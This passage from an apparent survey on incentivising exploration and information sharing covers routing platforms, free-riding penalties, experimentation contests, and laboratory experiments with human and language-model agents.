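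Simchowitz and Slivkins extend the result to worlds with random rewards and transitions, where the platform aims to collect enough visits to every combination that some policy reaches with at least a given probability. If the platform then publishes everything it has learned, and the same combinations are reachable in all possible worlds, regret over $K$ episodes grows as $K^{2/3}$. Ordinary learning algorithms, which don't have to persuade anyone, achieve $K^{1/2}$. Part of the difference comes from exploring first and using the results only afterwards, and Simchowitz and Slivkins do not know whether a better mechanism could close the gap.

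People also have to know the platform's algorithm and the prior in detail, and they can't change their plans partway through. The second restriction suits a patient who must choose a course of treatment in advance, but not a driver, who can turn around. More seriously, each person can visit only once, because the platform can't hide from returning visitors what they have already seen.

### Roads that change with use

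On real roads, each car adds to the traffic that later drivers face. *When Congestion Games Meet Mobile Crowdsourcing* (Li and Duan, 2022) studies a navigation platform whose drivers arrive one at a time and take whichever road looks quickest at that moment. One road is safe, and its travel time is multiplied by a fixed factor $\alpha<1$ each period and rises by $\Delta$ whenever somebody uses it. The other roads are risky. Their travel times follow the same rule, except that the factor switches at random between a low value, when the road is clearing, and a high value of at least 1, when it is jamming. Only a driver who takes a risky road can report on it, and her report may be wrong.

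The drivers know how road conditions change, so this is easier than exploring an unknown map. The platform still has to learn each road's current condition, and every attempt to find out changes the road a little.

Selfish drivers, like the customers who chose between a reliable service and a queue, sometimes explore too little and sometimes too much. They underuse a risky road when it is probably jamming and overuse it when it is probably clear. In one of Li and Duan's numerical examples, they switch from overuse to underuse when the probability of a jam reaches 0.45.

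Li and Duan measure the loss by the price of anarchy, here the worst-case ratio of travel costs under selfish choices to optimal travel costs. They discount costs by a factor of $\delta$ per period. If the platform shows every report, the price of anarchy is at least $1/(1-\delta)$, which is 20 for $\delta=0.95$ and grows without limit as $\delta$ approaches 1.

Their example has two roads, one safe and one risky. Suppose both take 30 minutes on average, each driver adds 0.3 minutes, and steady use keeps the safe road at 30. Drivers have no reason to try the risky road, so every trip takes 30 minutes, for a discounted total of 600. A planner would send the first driver down the risky road. If it is clear, it stays clear almost all the time, and later trips take 0.3 minutes each, for a discounted total of about 36.

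This is an extreme case. The risky road is almost always clear yet takes 30 minutes on average, so its rare jams must be huge. If jams occur 1 per cent of the time, each must multiply the travel time by 100.

Hiding everything is even worse. Suppose the risky road normally clears quickly but has a three-hour jam today, while the safe road is empty. Drivers who know only the long-run averages take the risky road and sit in the jam. A planner would send the next driver down the safe road and let the jam clear. The jam could be any length, so the price of anarchy is infinite.

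Li and Duan's mechanism always recommends the road that the planner would choose. It shows current travel times only if a driver without information would take a risky road when the planner wants her on the safe one. In the example with the jam, the driver sees the three hours and takes the safe road. Li and Duan prove that the price of anarchy is now at most $1/(1-\delta/2)$, which is about 1.9 for $\delta=0.95$ and never more than 2.

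The argument is more convincing for drivers who are too keen on the risky roads than for those who avoid them. In the example with two 30-minute roads, a driver without information would take the safe road by Li and Duan's own rule. The mechanism hides the travel times and recommends the risky road, and the bound holds only if she obeys. She may well have good reason to, because once somebody has found the risky road clear, the platform will recommend it to nearly everyone. The recommendation therefore usually means that the road is clear, and the few drivers who are exploring can't tell that they are. But the first driver has no such reason, and obeys only because both roads look equally quick to her.

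Drivers may also use several apps. In an extended version, *To Analyze and Regulate Human-in-the-loop Learning for Congestion Games* (Li and Duan, 2025) lets a share $\phi$ of drivers rely on this platform alone. With one driver arriving every period, the bound becomes the larger of $1/(1-\delta/2)$ and $1/(1-(1-\phi)\delta)$. It therefore doesn't change as long as at least half the drivers use only this platform. If only one in ten does, it rises to about 6.9 for $\delta=0.95$.

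The extended version also tests the mechanism on traffic data from Shanghai. Li and Duan took 728 readings from a map service over three hours on eight road segments between the main station and the Shanghai Tower. They fitted the model to these data and simulated drivers on it. Travel costs were at most 20 per cent above the optimum under the mechanism, more than twice the optimum when everything was shown, and more than 2.8 times the optimum when everything was hidden. The simulated drivers behaved as the model assumes, so the test shows that the mechanism can help outside the worst cases above, but not that real drivers would follow its advice.

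### Many drivers, and drivers who return

A platform that serves many users at once can give them different information. *Human-in-the-loop Learning for Dynamic Congestion Games* (Li and Duan, 2024) considers drivers who arrive in groups and do not know how often the risky roads jam in the long run. Here too, the price of anarchy is infinite if the platform hides everything, and also if its advice follows from the state of the roads by a fixed rule. The paper's mechanism gives one group of drivers no information and gives the others random recommendations whose probabilities depend on road conditions. This brings the price of anarchy below 5/4, and Li and Duan prove that no other mechanism based only on information can lower it further.

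In *To Optimize Human-in-the-loop Learning in Repeated Routing Games* (Li and Duan, 2024), commuters return every day and minimise their long-run costs. Each incurs the road's own cost, which switches between low and high, plus a congestion cost equal to the share of commuters on the same road. Of the agents in this work, these commuters come closest to the far-sighted agents of Hu and Duan.

Caring about the future does not solve the problem. Suppose the commuters have found every risky road in a bad state, and bad states last a long time. A planner would still send a tiny fraction of them to check each road every day, because this barely slows the group as a whole and everyone gains when a road improves. But no single commuter wants to do the checking. The price of anarchy can therefore be infinite whether the platform shares everything or hides everything.

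Because commuters remember the roads they took, Li and Duan's mechanism gives them randomised advice that depends on their experience. With $N$ risky roads, its price of anarchy is $1+1/(4N+3)$, the lowest that any mechanism using only information can achieve.

The remaining loss comes from commuters who already know a road is good. Suppose there is one risky road, which currently has no cost apart from congestion, and a safe road that costs 1 plus congestion. If everyone takes the risky road, each has a cost of 1, and nobody gains by switching. Moving a quarter of them to the safe road would lower the average cost to 0.875. But those who were on the risky road yesterday know it is good, and no message will make them leave. The ratio of 1 to 0.875 is 8/7, the value the formula gives for $N=1$.

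| Drivers | Everything shown | Everything hidden | Li and Duan's mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrive one at a time, myopic | At least $1/(1-\delta)$ | Infinite | At most $1/(1-\delta/2)$ |
| Arrive in groups, myopic | More than 2 | Infinite | Less than 5/4 |
| Return every day, far-sighted | Can be infinite | Can be infinite | $1+1/(4N+3)$ |

### How often honest agents need to pool

Exploring an unknown world can be difficult even when agents are not selfish. In *The Horizon Threshold in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reward-Free Exploration*, Barnea, Levy and Mansour (2026) ask how often agents must pool their findings when they all follow instructions. In each round, a central algorithm assigns every agent a policy to follow for one trip of $H$ steps, then collects all the results at the end of the round. Its goal is to learn the transitions well enough to plan nearly optimal trips for any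 rewards specified later.

On the route with ten junctions and three roads at each, a traveller who takes a wrong road can't get back that day. If all the travellers set out at once and share what they find only afterwards, it takes 59,049 of them to cover every possible route. If they share after every trip, three are enough. On the first day, each tries a different road at the first junction. On the second day, all three take the correct road there and each tries a different road at the next junction, and so on.

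| Rounds of pooling | Agents needed to cover every possibility |
|---|---|
| 1 | 59,049 |
| 2 | 243 |
| 5 | 9 |
| 10 | 3 |

Barnea and colleagues prove that this pattern is general. With $R < H$ rounds of pooling, any algorithm needs on the order of at least $A^{(H-1)/R}/R$ agents in the worst case. With $H$ rounds, their algorithm needs only on the order of $S^6H^6A/\varepsilon^2$ agents, up to logarithmic factors, where $\varepsilon$ is the reward the resulting plan may lose. The algorithm learns the map one step at a time. In each round, the agents use the map so far to get to every place they can reach at that step with reasonable probability, and they try every action there. The algorithm ignores places that are very hard to reach, because they hardly affect the value of any plan.

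The number of agents is polynomial but still large. For three states, two actions and ten steps, $S^6H^6A$ is about 1.5 billion. The best methods for a single agent who learns after each trip need on the order of $S^2H^3A$ trips in total, which is 18,000 here. Barnea and colleagues leave open whether working in parallel must take so many more trips.

This benchmark matters most for platforms whose users come once. If such a platform shares nothing until a batch of newcomers has finished, the batch may have to be exponentially large to find a long route. In a bandit, by contrast, ten agents who shared their findings once, after three rounds of private search, did almost as well as the planner.

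Agents who make repeated trips lose less by not sharing, because each learns from her own earlier trips. On the ten-junction route, a traveller on her own fails at most twice at each junction, so she finds the way after at most 20 failed trips. Three travellers who share what they learned every evening find it in at most ten days.

Their reasons for sharing may differ as well. Hu and Duan's far-sighted agents withhold good finds because a posted find makes the others stop searching. A traveller who has found the right road at the first junction has less reason to keep quiet, because if she tells the others, they can search further along the route and she benefits from what they find there. This applies only to partial progress, and it gives nobody a reason to make the failed trips herself when others might make them.

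None of the papers discussed here offers a mechanism for selfish agents who stay for many episodes in an unknown MDP. Simchowitz and Slivkins's agents leave after one episode, Li and Duan's commuters know the rules by which roads change, and Barnea and colleagues' agents follow instructions. CAOS, which shares results only with agents who do their assigned exploring, seems a natural candidate, but each member would have to compare staying in the group with leaving it under every MDP she still thinks possible.

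## When the designer can also pay or charge

So far, designers could influence learners only through information. Payments can also help, as the ten diners from the first section show. If they are myopic, they return to the restaurant worth 0.6 every evening, for a total of 18.0. If the town pays slightly more than 0.1 to anyone who tries a new restaurant on the first evening, all ten explore. If they also post their results, the total rises to about 23.2, which matches the planner's. Far-sighted diners would accept the payment too, because it makes up for the worse meal they expect and anything they learn can only help. The town spends about 1.0, and the diners' meals are worth 5.2 more.

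A fine of the same size on anyone who goes back to the known place would also work, and nobody would pay it. But either scheme requires the town to know who ate where. If a diner only has to say that she tried somewhere new, she can eat at the known place and invent a review.

### Fining agents whose choices nobody sees

Krishnamurthy and colleagues study a coordinator who sees neither choices nor rewards. $M$ agents face the same options for $T$ rounds. Each option has $d$ known features, and its average reward is a weighted sum of them. The weights are unknown and the same for all agents, so trying one option also gives information about the others. Each reward includes random noise with variance 1.

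From time to time the coordinator asks every agent for her current estimate of the weights. The coordinator sends each agent the pooled statistics of all the others and may fine her. Agents cannot talk to one another, and each wants to minimise her regret plus her fines.

The coordinator can check the reports because the contract specifies exactly which options to try. Between two reports, an agent must always pick the option with the highest plausible reward given what she knew at the last report, ignoring anything she has seen since. The coordinator also knows what the agent knew at that point, so she can work out in advance what an honest agent would have tried and how precise the resulting estimate would be. She then compares the reported estimate with the other agents' newest results, which the agent cannot have copied because the coordinator has not yet shared them.

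Suppose the agents need to estimate only one number, the average reward of an unfamiliar option, and the contract requires ten agents to try it 100 times each before the first report. An honest agent's average has variance 1/100, and the average of the other nine has variance 1/900. Their difference has variance 0.0111 whatever the option is worth, because the true value cancels out. The coordinator divides the difference by the square root of 0.0111 to get $z$, which has mean 0 and variance 1 if the agent is honest. If the agent made only 50 trials, the variance of $z$ is 1.9.

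The fine depends on $x=z^2$ and a small constant $\kappa$:

$$P=\frac{\sqrt{2\pi x}}{(1+x)^{1+\kappa}}\,e^{x/2}-\frac1\kappa .$$

For an honest agent, the probability density of $x$ is $e^{-x/2}/\sqrt{2\pi x}$. Multiplying this by the first term of the fine gives $(1+x)^{-(1+\kappa)}$, which integrates to $1/\kappa$, so the average fine is zero. If the variance of $z$ is above 1, large values of $x$ are more common, the exponentials no longer cancel, and the average fine is infinite. It is also infinite if an agent explores as prescribed but adds a constant to her estimate. With several weights, the coordinator computes one $z$ for each and averages the fines.

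If everyone else is honest, no reduction in regret can outweigh an infinite expected fine, so honesty is an equilibrium. All agents then make the same choice in every round and contribute equally. Each agent's regret is of order $d\sqrt{T/M}$, up to logarithmic factors, compared with $d\sqrt T$ for an agent learning alone. This is the full factor of $\sqrt M$ reduction that altruistic agents could achieve.

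For the case of a single report, Krishnamurthy and colleagues show that nobody free-rides in any equilibrium. If the others explored too little, their pooled results would be noisier, and an agent would have to explore more than the contract asks to keep the variance of $z$ at 1, so the agents cannot all explore too little at once.

The fines do not rule out a shared bias, however. If all ten agents add 0.2 to their estimates, their reports agree and nobody expects a fine, because the coordinator has no independent knowledge of the truth. An agent who then reported honestly would stand out and expect an infinite fine. Agents have no reason to agree on such a bias, since it gives all of them worse information, but honesty is each agent's best choice only if the others are honest too.

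### How much an infinite average fine deters

The result depends on fines that are almost never charged. Krishnamurthy and colleagues set $\kappa$ to 0.1 in their tests. With one number to estimate, the coordinator then pays an honest agent about 98 per cent of the time, at most 10 per report, and fines it the rest of the time. The payments and fines balance only because of outcomes that never happen in practice, since half of the average of the first term comes from reports more than 32 standard deviations away from the others. Without deviations of more than five standard deviations, which occur about once in 1.7 million reports, the coordinator pays each honest agent about 7 per report.

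The check also gets weaker over time. Suppose the ten agents have pooled their first 100 trials each, and the contract requires 100 more from each agent. An agent who skips all of them can still report an estimate based on the 1,000 pooled trials, while an honest agent's is based on 1,100. The variance of $z$ is 1.045 for the free rider and 1 for the honest agent. The free rider's expected fine is still infinite in theory, but if no court would enforce a fine above 93,000, skipping the whole batch costs her only about 0.4 on average. She gains by skipping if each trial would lose her more than 0.004 in reward.

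The fine is also sensitive to the assumed noise. If rewards vary even slightly more than the coordinator assumes, the variance of $z$ is above 1 for honest agents too, and their expected fine is infinite.

In simulations the mechanism does better than these extremes suggest. Krishnamurthy and colleagues based one test on MovieLens, a set of film ratings, with ten agents choosing among 1,682 films for 4,096 rounds. One agent never explored and always picked the film that looked best. It had lower regret than the nine honest agents, but its fines were so much higher that it ended up worse off. Most of the difference came in the early reports. Krishnamurthy and colleagues explain that honest agents also stop exploring later on. A second reason is that as the pool grows, an agent's own trials matter less to the precision of its report.

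Honest agents also paid fines, which is odd because the formula implies that the coordinator should mostly have been paying them. Krishnamurthy and colleagues suggest dividing all fines equally among the agents. This hardly changes anyone's incentives, since with ten agents each gets back only a tenth of her own fine.

In a second test with artificial data, the fines clearly separated honest agents from a free rider that followed the contract up to three-quarters of the time, but did not do so reliably when the free rider followed it 90 per cent of the time or more. Noise 20 per cent above the assumed level did little harm, but at 50 per cent above, honest agents also paid heavy fines.

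The theory also assumes that agents can cheat only by exploring too little or adding a constant to their estimates. They cannot choose that constant based on their data, and they know nothing about the options beforehand. Suppose a hospital has access to an old study with 150 patients. It could skip its own 100 trials and report the study's average. The variance of $z$ would then be 0.7, so the hospital would appear more honest than hospitals that ran their trials. Two hospitals could also weaken the check by swapping results in private.

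The definition of free-riding also has a gap. It covers agents who learn less than they should about everything, but an ordinary free rider tries the best option she knows instead of unfamiliar ones. If each option has a separate reward, the check still detects her, because her estimates of the neglected options are too noisy.

### Paying only for success

A designer who pays for results doesn't need to check who tried what. In 2006 Netflix offered $1 million for a 10 per cent improvement in its film recommendations, and nobody knew at the start whether that was possible. Halac, Kartik and Liu (2016), in *Contests for Experimentation*, ask how such a contest should divide its prize and what it should announce along the way. The designer benefits only from the first success, and contestants gain nothing from the innovation except the prize.

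Two contestants and two periods are enough to show the main idea. The innovation is possible with probability $p_0$. In each period a contestant may pay $c$ to try, and if the innovation is possible she succeeds with probability $\lambda$. The prize is $w$. *Experimenting with Contests for Experimentation* (Deck and Kimbrough, 2017) uses $w=\$40$, $c=\$6$, and $p_0=0.8$ in a laboratory version. The first case is $\lambda=0.75$.

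**Announce successes, winner takes all.** If both contestants succeed in the same period, they split the prize, so a success is worth $25 on average against a rival who is also trying. A first attempt is worth 0.8 × 0.75 × 25, or $15, and both try. If both fail, the chance that the innovation is possible drops to 0.2 and a second attempt is worth only $3.75, so both stop. Even a contestant who expected her rival to stop would only break even by trying again.

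Suppose the designer hides successes and gives the whole prize to the first contestant who succeeds. A contestant who has failed then doesn't know whether her rival has already won. The rival has failed too with probability 0.625, and otherwise the prize is gone, so a second attempt is worth 0.625 × $3.75, or about $2.34.

Suppose the designer instead announces each success and splits the prize equally among everyone who succeeds by the end. If both learners fail at first, both stop, as before. If only one fails, she knows that the innovation is possible and that she can still win half the prize. A second attempt is worth $15 to her, so she makes it, even though the designer already has the innovation.

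**Hidden successes, equal sharing.** A contestant who has failed doesn't know how her rival did. A second attempt is worth $15 if the rival has succeeded (probability 0.375) and $3.75 if the rival has failed (probability 0.625). Its expected value is $7.97, more than the $6 cost of an attempt, so each contestant tries again after a failure.

When $\lambda=0.25$, announcing is better by the same calculations. A single failure is then weaker evidence that the innovation is impossible, and after two failures the probability that it is possible is still 0.69. The table gives the chance that at least one contestant succeeds.

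| Contest | $\lambda=0.25$ | $\lambda=0.75$ |
|---|---|---|
| Announce, winner takes all | 0.547 | 0.750 |
| Announce, share equally | 0.547 | 0.750 |
| Hide, winner takes all | 0.350 | 0.750 |
| Hide, share equally | 0.512 | 0.797 |

(In the hidden, shared contest with $\lambda=0.25$, each contestant who has failed tries again with probability 0.8.)

Hiding results helps because it keeps a contestant from learning that her rival has failed, which is when the designer most needs her to continue. But if the winner takes the whole prize, she can win only if her rival has failed, so she decides as if she had seen the failure. Sharing the prize makes her attempt worth something even if her rival has succeeded. The two experimenters who hid their results in an earlier section didn't need a shared prize, because one player's success took nothing from the other.

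### Which contest is better

The full model of Halac and colleagues has $N$ contestants and runs in continuous time. Effort costs $c$, successes arrive at rate $\lambda$ per unit of time, and the prize is $w$. If the designer announces successes and the winner takes all, contestants stop when their shared belief that the innovation is possible falls to $c/(\lambda w)$. A planner would stop at $c/(\lambda v)$, where $v$ is the value of the innovation, so the thresholds are equal only if $w = v$. No other way of dividing the prize does better when successes are public, and no other disclosure rule does better when the winner takes all.

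To compare this contest with the hidden, shared one, take two contestants at the moment when they would stop under public announcements. In the hidden contest, each still has to consider two cases. If her rival has failed, she is indifferent between going on and stopping. What matters is therefore whether she would go on if her rival had succeeded, when she would be sure that the innovation is possible but could win only half the prize. In a 2015 draft, Halac and colleagues show that hiding and sharing is better exactly when

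$$\frac{\lambda w}{2}>c .$$

This condition also separates the two columns of the table, since $\lambda w/2$ is $5 in one and $15 in the other, and the cost is $6. With more than two contestants, it is necessary but not sufficient. A sufficient condition is that $\lambda w/N$ is at least $c$, so that a contestant would go on even if she knew that all her rivals had succeeded.

More contestants can help in a hidden contest. In one of their examples, the innovation is possible with probability 0.9 and $\lambda w$ is five times $c$. If successes are announced, the probability of success is 0.875 for any number of contestants. If successes are hidden and the prize is shared, it is 0.896 with two contestants, 0.899 with four and 0.896 with ten. These gains are small, but the probability cannot exceed 0.9.

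Between the two extremes, the designer can share the prize and make an announcement only once a set number of contestants have succeeded. Halac and colleagues prove that this is best among contests that never pay a later success more than an earlier one. The right number is the largest $n$ for which $\lambda w/n$ is at least $c$. In the example above, with ten contestants, the designer should stay silent until five have succeeded.

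A contestant who has succeeded might spoil the plan by telling her rivals, but she would do so only if the news made them give up. When $\lambda w/N$ is at least $c$, learning that the innovation is possible makes them try harder, so she keeps quiet. If she could prove her success only by giving away the invention, she would keep quiet even when $\lambda w/N$ is below $c$.

Hiding successes also wastes effort. In the two-period example with $\lambda=0.75$, contestants make 0.8 more attempts on average in the hidden, shared contest than in the announced one, at a cost of $4.80. Of these extra attempts, 0.3 come after the rival has already succeeded and are useless. The chance of success rises by only 0.047. A planner who counts the contestants' costs would therefore prefer the hidden, shared contest only if the innovation is worth more than about $102, two and a half times the prize.

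With a larger budget, she would do better to announce everything. A winner-takes-all prize of $64 would make both contestants try again after two failures, and neither would try once the other had succeeded. The hidden, shared contest gets both to try twice for a prize of just over $30. A draft by Halac and colleagues cites Moroni's result that public information is optimal if spending is unlimited. Hiding is thus a way to get more attempts from a prize that is smaller than the innovation warrants. But it delays the result until the contest's deadline, which matters if the innovation is urgent.

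### What money can fix and silence cannot

A subsidy, unlike a silent window, can make a myopic diner explore even if she already knows a good place.

Payments can also spread the loss from exploring across the group when only a few people should explore. The threat of exclusion was not enough to make two of the ten diners give up 0.25 each on the second evening so that everyone could gain 0.057 on the last. But if the other eight pay 0.05 each and the two explorers receive 0.2 each, each of the ten gains about 0.007 overall.

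A toll of 0.5 on the risky road can make a quarter of the commuters leave it even when they know it is clear, which no message could do. Those who remain face 0.75 in congestion and pay 0.5 in tolls, the same 1.25 total that the others face on the safe road. The platform can return the revenue equally to everyone.

All of these schemes need someone who has a budget or can collect money as well as pay it. Prizes require the least of participants because the designer only has to pay as promised, but she must be able to recognise a success. Subsidies and tolls require her to see what people chose. Krishnamurthy and colleagues' fines don't require this, but they must be allowed to grow very large, under a contract that people cannot leave. Hospitals in a joint trial might sign a milder version of such a contract. A review site cannot fine its visitors, but a site that also takes bookings could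 offer a discount on a hotel nobody has reviewed yet, because it would know who had stayed there.

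## What people and language-model agents do

The arguments so far are about how rational agents would respond to each scheme. People may explore out of curiosity or share a good find out of goodwill, and a language model may stop exploring for reasons unrelated to strategy. Experimenters have tested the remedies for too little exploration less thoroughly than the claim that open sharing causes it.

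### Waiting for someone else to try

In *Bandits in the lab*, Hoelzemann and Klein (2021) had 100 people at a Sydney university play the game in which one success proves that a risky option is good. The safe option paid 10 points a second. The risky option was good with probability one half. A good one paid 2,500 points about once every 100 seconds, or 25 a second on average, and a bad one never paid. The computer ended each game at a random moment, after two minutes on average. Each person played six games in a group of two or three, could switch options at any time, and saw the others' choices and payoffs on screen.

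In half the groups, the risky option had the same quality for every member, so members could learn from each other. In the other half, the computer drew the quality separately for each member. These players saw the same kind of information but could learn nothing from it, so their choices show how people explore when they cannot free-ride.

With these payoffs, a lone player should stop once her belief that the option is good falls to 0.233, after 119 seconds of failed trials. A planner with two players would continue until the belief falls to 0.103, after 216 seconds in total. Under open sharing, the theory has many equilibria. In the one with the highest payoffs for players, everyone explores until the belief reaches 0.233 and then stops permanently. The others include the turn-taking equilibria of Keller and colleagues.

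| | Pairs, same quality | Pairs, separate quality | Trios, same quality | Trios, separate quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of time spent exploring before a success | 59% | 82% | 54% | 84% |
| The same, in the free-riding range | 51% | 78% | 51% | 78% |
| Share of time with exactly one explorer | 63% | 20% | 50% | 8% |
| Switches per player per game | 3.1 | 0.8 | 2.3 | 0.8 |
| Players who explored first and never resumed after stopping | 29% | 83% | 33% | 79% |
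| Average payoff in points | 1,236 | 1,031 | 1,420 | 981 |

The first row overstates free-riding, because two people who learn from each other also become pessimistic sooner. The second row corrects for this by comparing players with similar beliefs, between 0.233 and about 0.35. In that range, the turn-taking equilibria always have someone waiting. Each member of a pair explored about half the time in that range, so the two together produced information only 30 per cent faster than one person with nobody to learn from.

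People did not follow the simple equilibrium that would have paid them most. They switched back and forth, and for much of the time one member of a group explored alone while the others watched. Hoelzemann and Klein think people liked the idea of taking turns. Eye-tracking supports the view that they were learning from each other. In pairs, 39 per cent of people's glances went to their partner's payoffs when these were informative, and 14 per cent when they were not.

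Their timing was less exact than the theory predicts. People also held back at beliefs above the free-riding range, where exploring is worthwhile whatever the others do. They kept exploring below 0.233, where nobody should explore in either kind of equilibrium described above. In the games that lasted long enough for beliefs to fall that low, pairs spent about half their time on the risky option and trios about a third. People with separate options spent even more, so this seems to reflect stubbornness or hope rather than concern for the partner. The extra exploration still moves a pair towards the planner's optimum, so open sharing may lose less in practice than in theory.

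The theoretical loss from free-riding is small. A lone player expects 1,621 points, while each member of a pair expects about 1,690 with turn-taking and 1,715 under a planner. An experiment of this size could not detect a 25-point gap when individual payoffs range from zero to several thousand, so Hoelzemann and Klein draw most of their conclusions from behaviour. They show that people free-ride when results are public, but not how much welfare they lose by doing so.

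An earlier experiment by Boyce, Bruner and McKee (2016), *Strategic Experimentation in the Lab*, gives similar evidence. Two players played for two periods, and exploring cost one of them less, so both knew who should explore first. Players adjusted their choices to the chance of learning from each other, but the paper attributes part of the shortage of exploration to mistakes.

### Seeing the partner's effort

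If people hold back when they can watch each other, hiding what each one does should make them try harder. *How teams overcome free-riding in strategic experimentation* (Brütt, 2025) tested a version of this prediction with 384 students in Amsterdam, who worked in pairs on projects that were good with probability one half. In each of two stages, each partner chose an effort between 0 and 100 per cent, and each additional unit of effort cost more than the last. If partners shared a project and it was good, the chance of a breakthrough equalled the average of their efforts. A breakthrough paid €13 to both partners and ended the project, so nobody could hide success. Brütt varied whether partners saw each other's effort after the first stage, and whether they shared one project or worked on two separate ones, where one partner's failure revealed nothing about the other's project.

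The theory predicts that partners who share a project will try less at first if they can see each other's effort. The predicted first-stage effort is 10 per cent when effort is visible and 34 per cent when it is hidden, while a planner would choose 100 per cent. If both partners put in 34 per cent and nothing happens, the chance that the project is good drops from 0.50 to 0.40. If both put in 10 per cent, it drops only to 0.47. A partner who sees high effort fail will give up sooner, so each has a reason to hold back at first to keep the other hopeful.

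The students did the reverse and tried harder when their efforts were visible. They understood the discouraging effect, since their beliefs moved in the predicted direction after a failure and they expected their partner's to do so too, but they did not cut their effort to avoid it. Brütt's explanation is that people lead by example when others can see them, which sets a norm of high effort. Efforts also varied less when they were visible. Visibility raised effort about as much for partners with separate projects as for those with a joint project, though pairs with a joint project tried harder.

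This finding matters for the design of a silent window, which hides choices as well as results. If visible effort encourages people, a platform might do better to hide what people found but show that they searched, as in the two-player plan of Heidhues and colleagues. But Brütt's partners shared the prize, which gave each a direct interest in the other's effort and made them feel like a team. Hoelzemann and Klein's players kept their own payoffs, and they free-rode even though they could see each other's choices. Neither experiment shows how strangers on a review site, who share no prize, would respond to seeing each other's effort.

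A public leaderboard comes closer to a choice between open and hidden results. *Public Leaderboard Feedback in Sampling Competition* (Hudja, Roberson and Rosokha, 2022) studies contestants who pay for each draw and compete to have the best one by a fixed date. Its theory predicts that showing the standings can reduce both the number of draws and the expected value of the winning one, and its laboratory results largely support this. A contestant who sees an excellent draw on the board may give up because she is unlikely to beat it, whereas a diner in Hu and Duan's model who reads about an excellent restaurant stops looking because she can eat there.

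### Groups that meet now and then

The best-known experiment on intermittent communication is Bernstein, Shore and Lazer (2018), *How intermittent breaks in interaction improve collective intelligence*. Groups of three looked for the shortest round trip through 25 cities. Each person attempted a map in 17 rounds of 50 seconds. Members of some groups saw one another's latest routes in every round, others only in rounds 4, 7, 10, 13 and 16, and others never.

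| Members saw each other's routes | Trials in which someone found the shortest route | Different routes tried per group | Trials in which someone found the shortest route, when people could reload their own best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every round | 33.3% | 21.4 | 39.1% |
| Every third round | 48.3% | 27.5 | 39.3% |
| Never | 44.1% | 30.5 | 38.1% |

Groups with breaks found the shortest route more often than groups in constant contact, and the difference is significant after controlling for the map and people's ability. They found it about as often as people who never saw each other's work. All the routes they submitted were, on average, as good as those from groups in constant contact, and both did clearly better than groups with no contact. So breaks preserved most of the variety of separate search and most of the benefit of copying.

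This resembles the effect of Hu and Duan's silent window on myopic agents, but the task is a search problem with no free-riding. Subjects earned 50 cents for each round in which they submitted the shortest route. Until someone had found it, a subject lost nothing by trying a different route, whereas a diner who tries a new restaurant may get a worse dinner. The software displayed the routes automatically, so nobody could withhold a good one. The experiment therefore tests whether constant contact makes people too similar, but it leaves out free-riding and withholding, the two motives that drive the far-sighted case.

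Routes also differ from restaurants in that people can combine them. The largest improvements came in rounds when members saw each other's routes after working apart, and even the person with the best route improved. The others' routes were worse overall but contained good stretches that hers lacked. In Hu and Duan's model, an agent gains nothing from hearing about an option worse than her own best. That is also why their agents normally need silence only at the start, whereas these groups kept gaining from repeated breaks.

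The last column of the table weakens the analogy further, because the case for breaks is weak in the condition most like a bandit. In this second set of trials, people could reload their own best route with one click, as Hu and Duan's agents can. All three arrangements then found the shortest route about equally often. People who could return to a good solution tried 20 to 30 per cent fewer different routes, so being apart no longer produced much variety. The best route in groups with breaks was still somewhat shorter on average than in groups with constant contact, but the advantage was well under half as large as without the feature.

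### Ten copies of a small model

With language-model agents, an experimenter can change who sees what and hold everything else fixed. Ilami and Heydari ran ten copies of Qwen2.5, a small open-weight model with seven billion parameters, for 20 rounds in each of six games. They ran 1,080 episodes, twelve for each combination of game and setting. Every agent saw its own history and an anonymous summary of the previous round. The designer could add up to ninety observation links at random.

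In the discovery game, an agent can take a safe reward of 10 or pay 8 to try an option of unknown value. The option is in fact always worth 24 to every agent. In the public-goods game, an agent can put up to 20 tokens into a pool, which the experimenters multiply by five and split equally among the group. Each token contributed returns half a token to its owner and five to the group in total, so a selfish agent keeps all its tokens.

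| Game | Welfare with no links | Welfare with all 90 links | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | 1,823 | 2,031 | 2,053 |
| Public goods | 9,299 | 5,514 | 12,830 |

(Welfare is the group's total, with each later round discounted by 5 per cent. The last column follows from the payoffs, for a group that always takes the best joint action.)

More observation helped in the discovery game but did serious harm in the public-goods game, where average contributions fell from the equivalent of about 13 tokens a round to about 6. Agents copied the peers they could see, which spread the practice of keeping tokens. In the other four games, more links raised welfare when agents had to guess a joint total and made no clear difference when everyone had to cooperate to gain anything. More links lowered welfare in a threshold version of the public-goods game and in a game about a crowded bar.

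The discovery result does not necessarily contradict the theory that agents who see each other explore too little, because exploring in this game already benefits the individual. The unknown option is worth 24 and costs 8, for a net 16, compared with 10 for the safe option. An agent that has learned this should choose the unknown option in every remaining round, whatever the others do. Most of the "exploring" here is repeated use of a good option that the group has already found.

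In every condition, including the one with no links, the summary told every agent the best reward anyone had discovered so far, so the links added only information about peers' choices. Without links, the agents obtained about 70 per cent of what the unknown option could add to welfare, and with all links they obtained 97 per cent. The agents were probably slow to act on reward information they already had, and seeing peers choose the option probably persuaded them.

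A small change would turn this into a test of free-riding. Suppose the unknown option gave a reward of 24 with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing. An agent that tried it in the first round would get 15.6 less on average than the safe reward. The chance of finding a good option would be worth about 7.1 to that agent over the rest of the game and about 71 to all ten agents together. The group would therefore benefit if one agent tried it, but no self-interested agent would do so. Extra visibility can make agents wait for each other only in a game like this.

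Ilami and Heydari also varied the timing of the links, spreading a fixed total evenly or concentrating it early or late. No difference between early and late disclosure was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. In the discovery game, the results for all the schedules were within 1 per cent of one another. This is weak evidence about silent windows, because the agents learned the best reward in every round under every schedule.

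These results all come from one model, much weaker than the models that companies now deploy as agents, and Ilami and Heydari present the pattern as a regularity within that population. A stronger model might immediately work out that 24 minus 8 is more than 10, which would remove most of the gain from links in the discovery game.

### One shared success and sixteen agents

*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) tests newer models. Sixteen agents each have one job to finish within four rounds, and each is told to care only about its own job. In each round, an agent can send its job to server A or server B, or wait. B handles two jobs a round. A is down for two rounds and then recovers to six jobs a round, but the status report that all the agents read is two rounds old and still lists A as unavailable, so an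 agent has to try A to find out that it has recovered.

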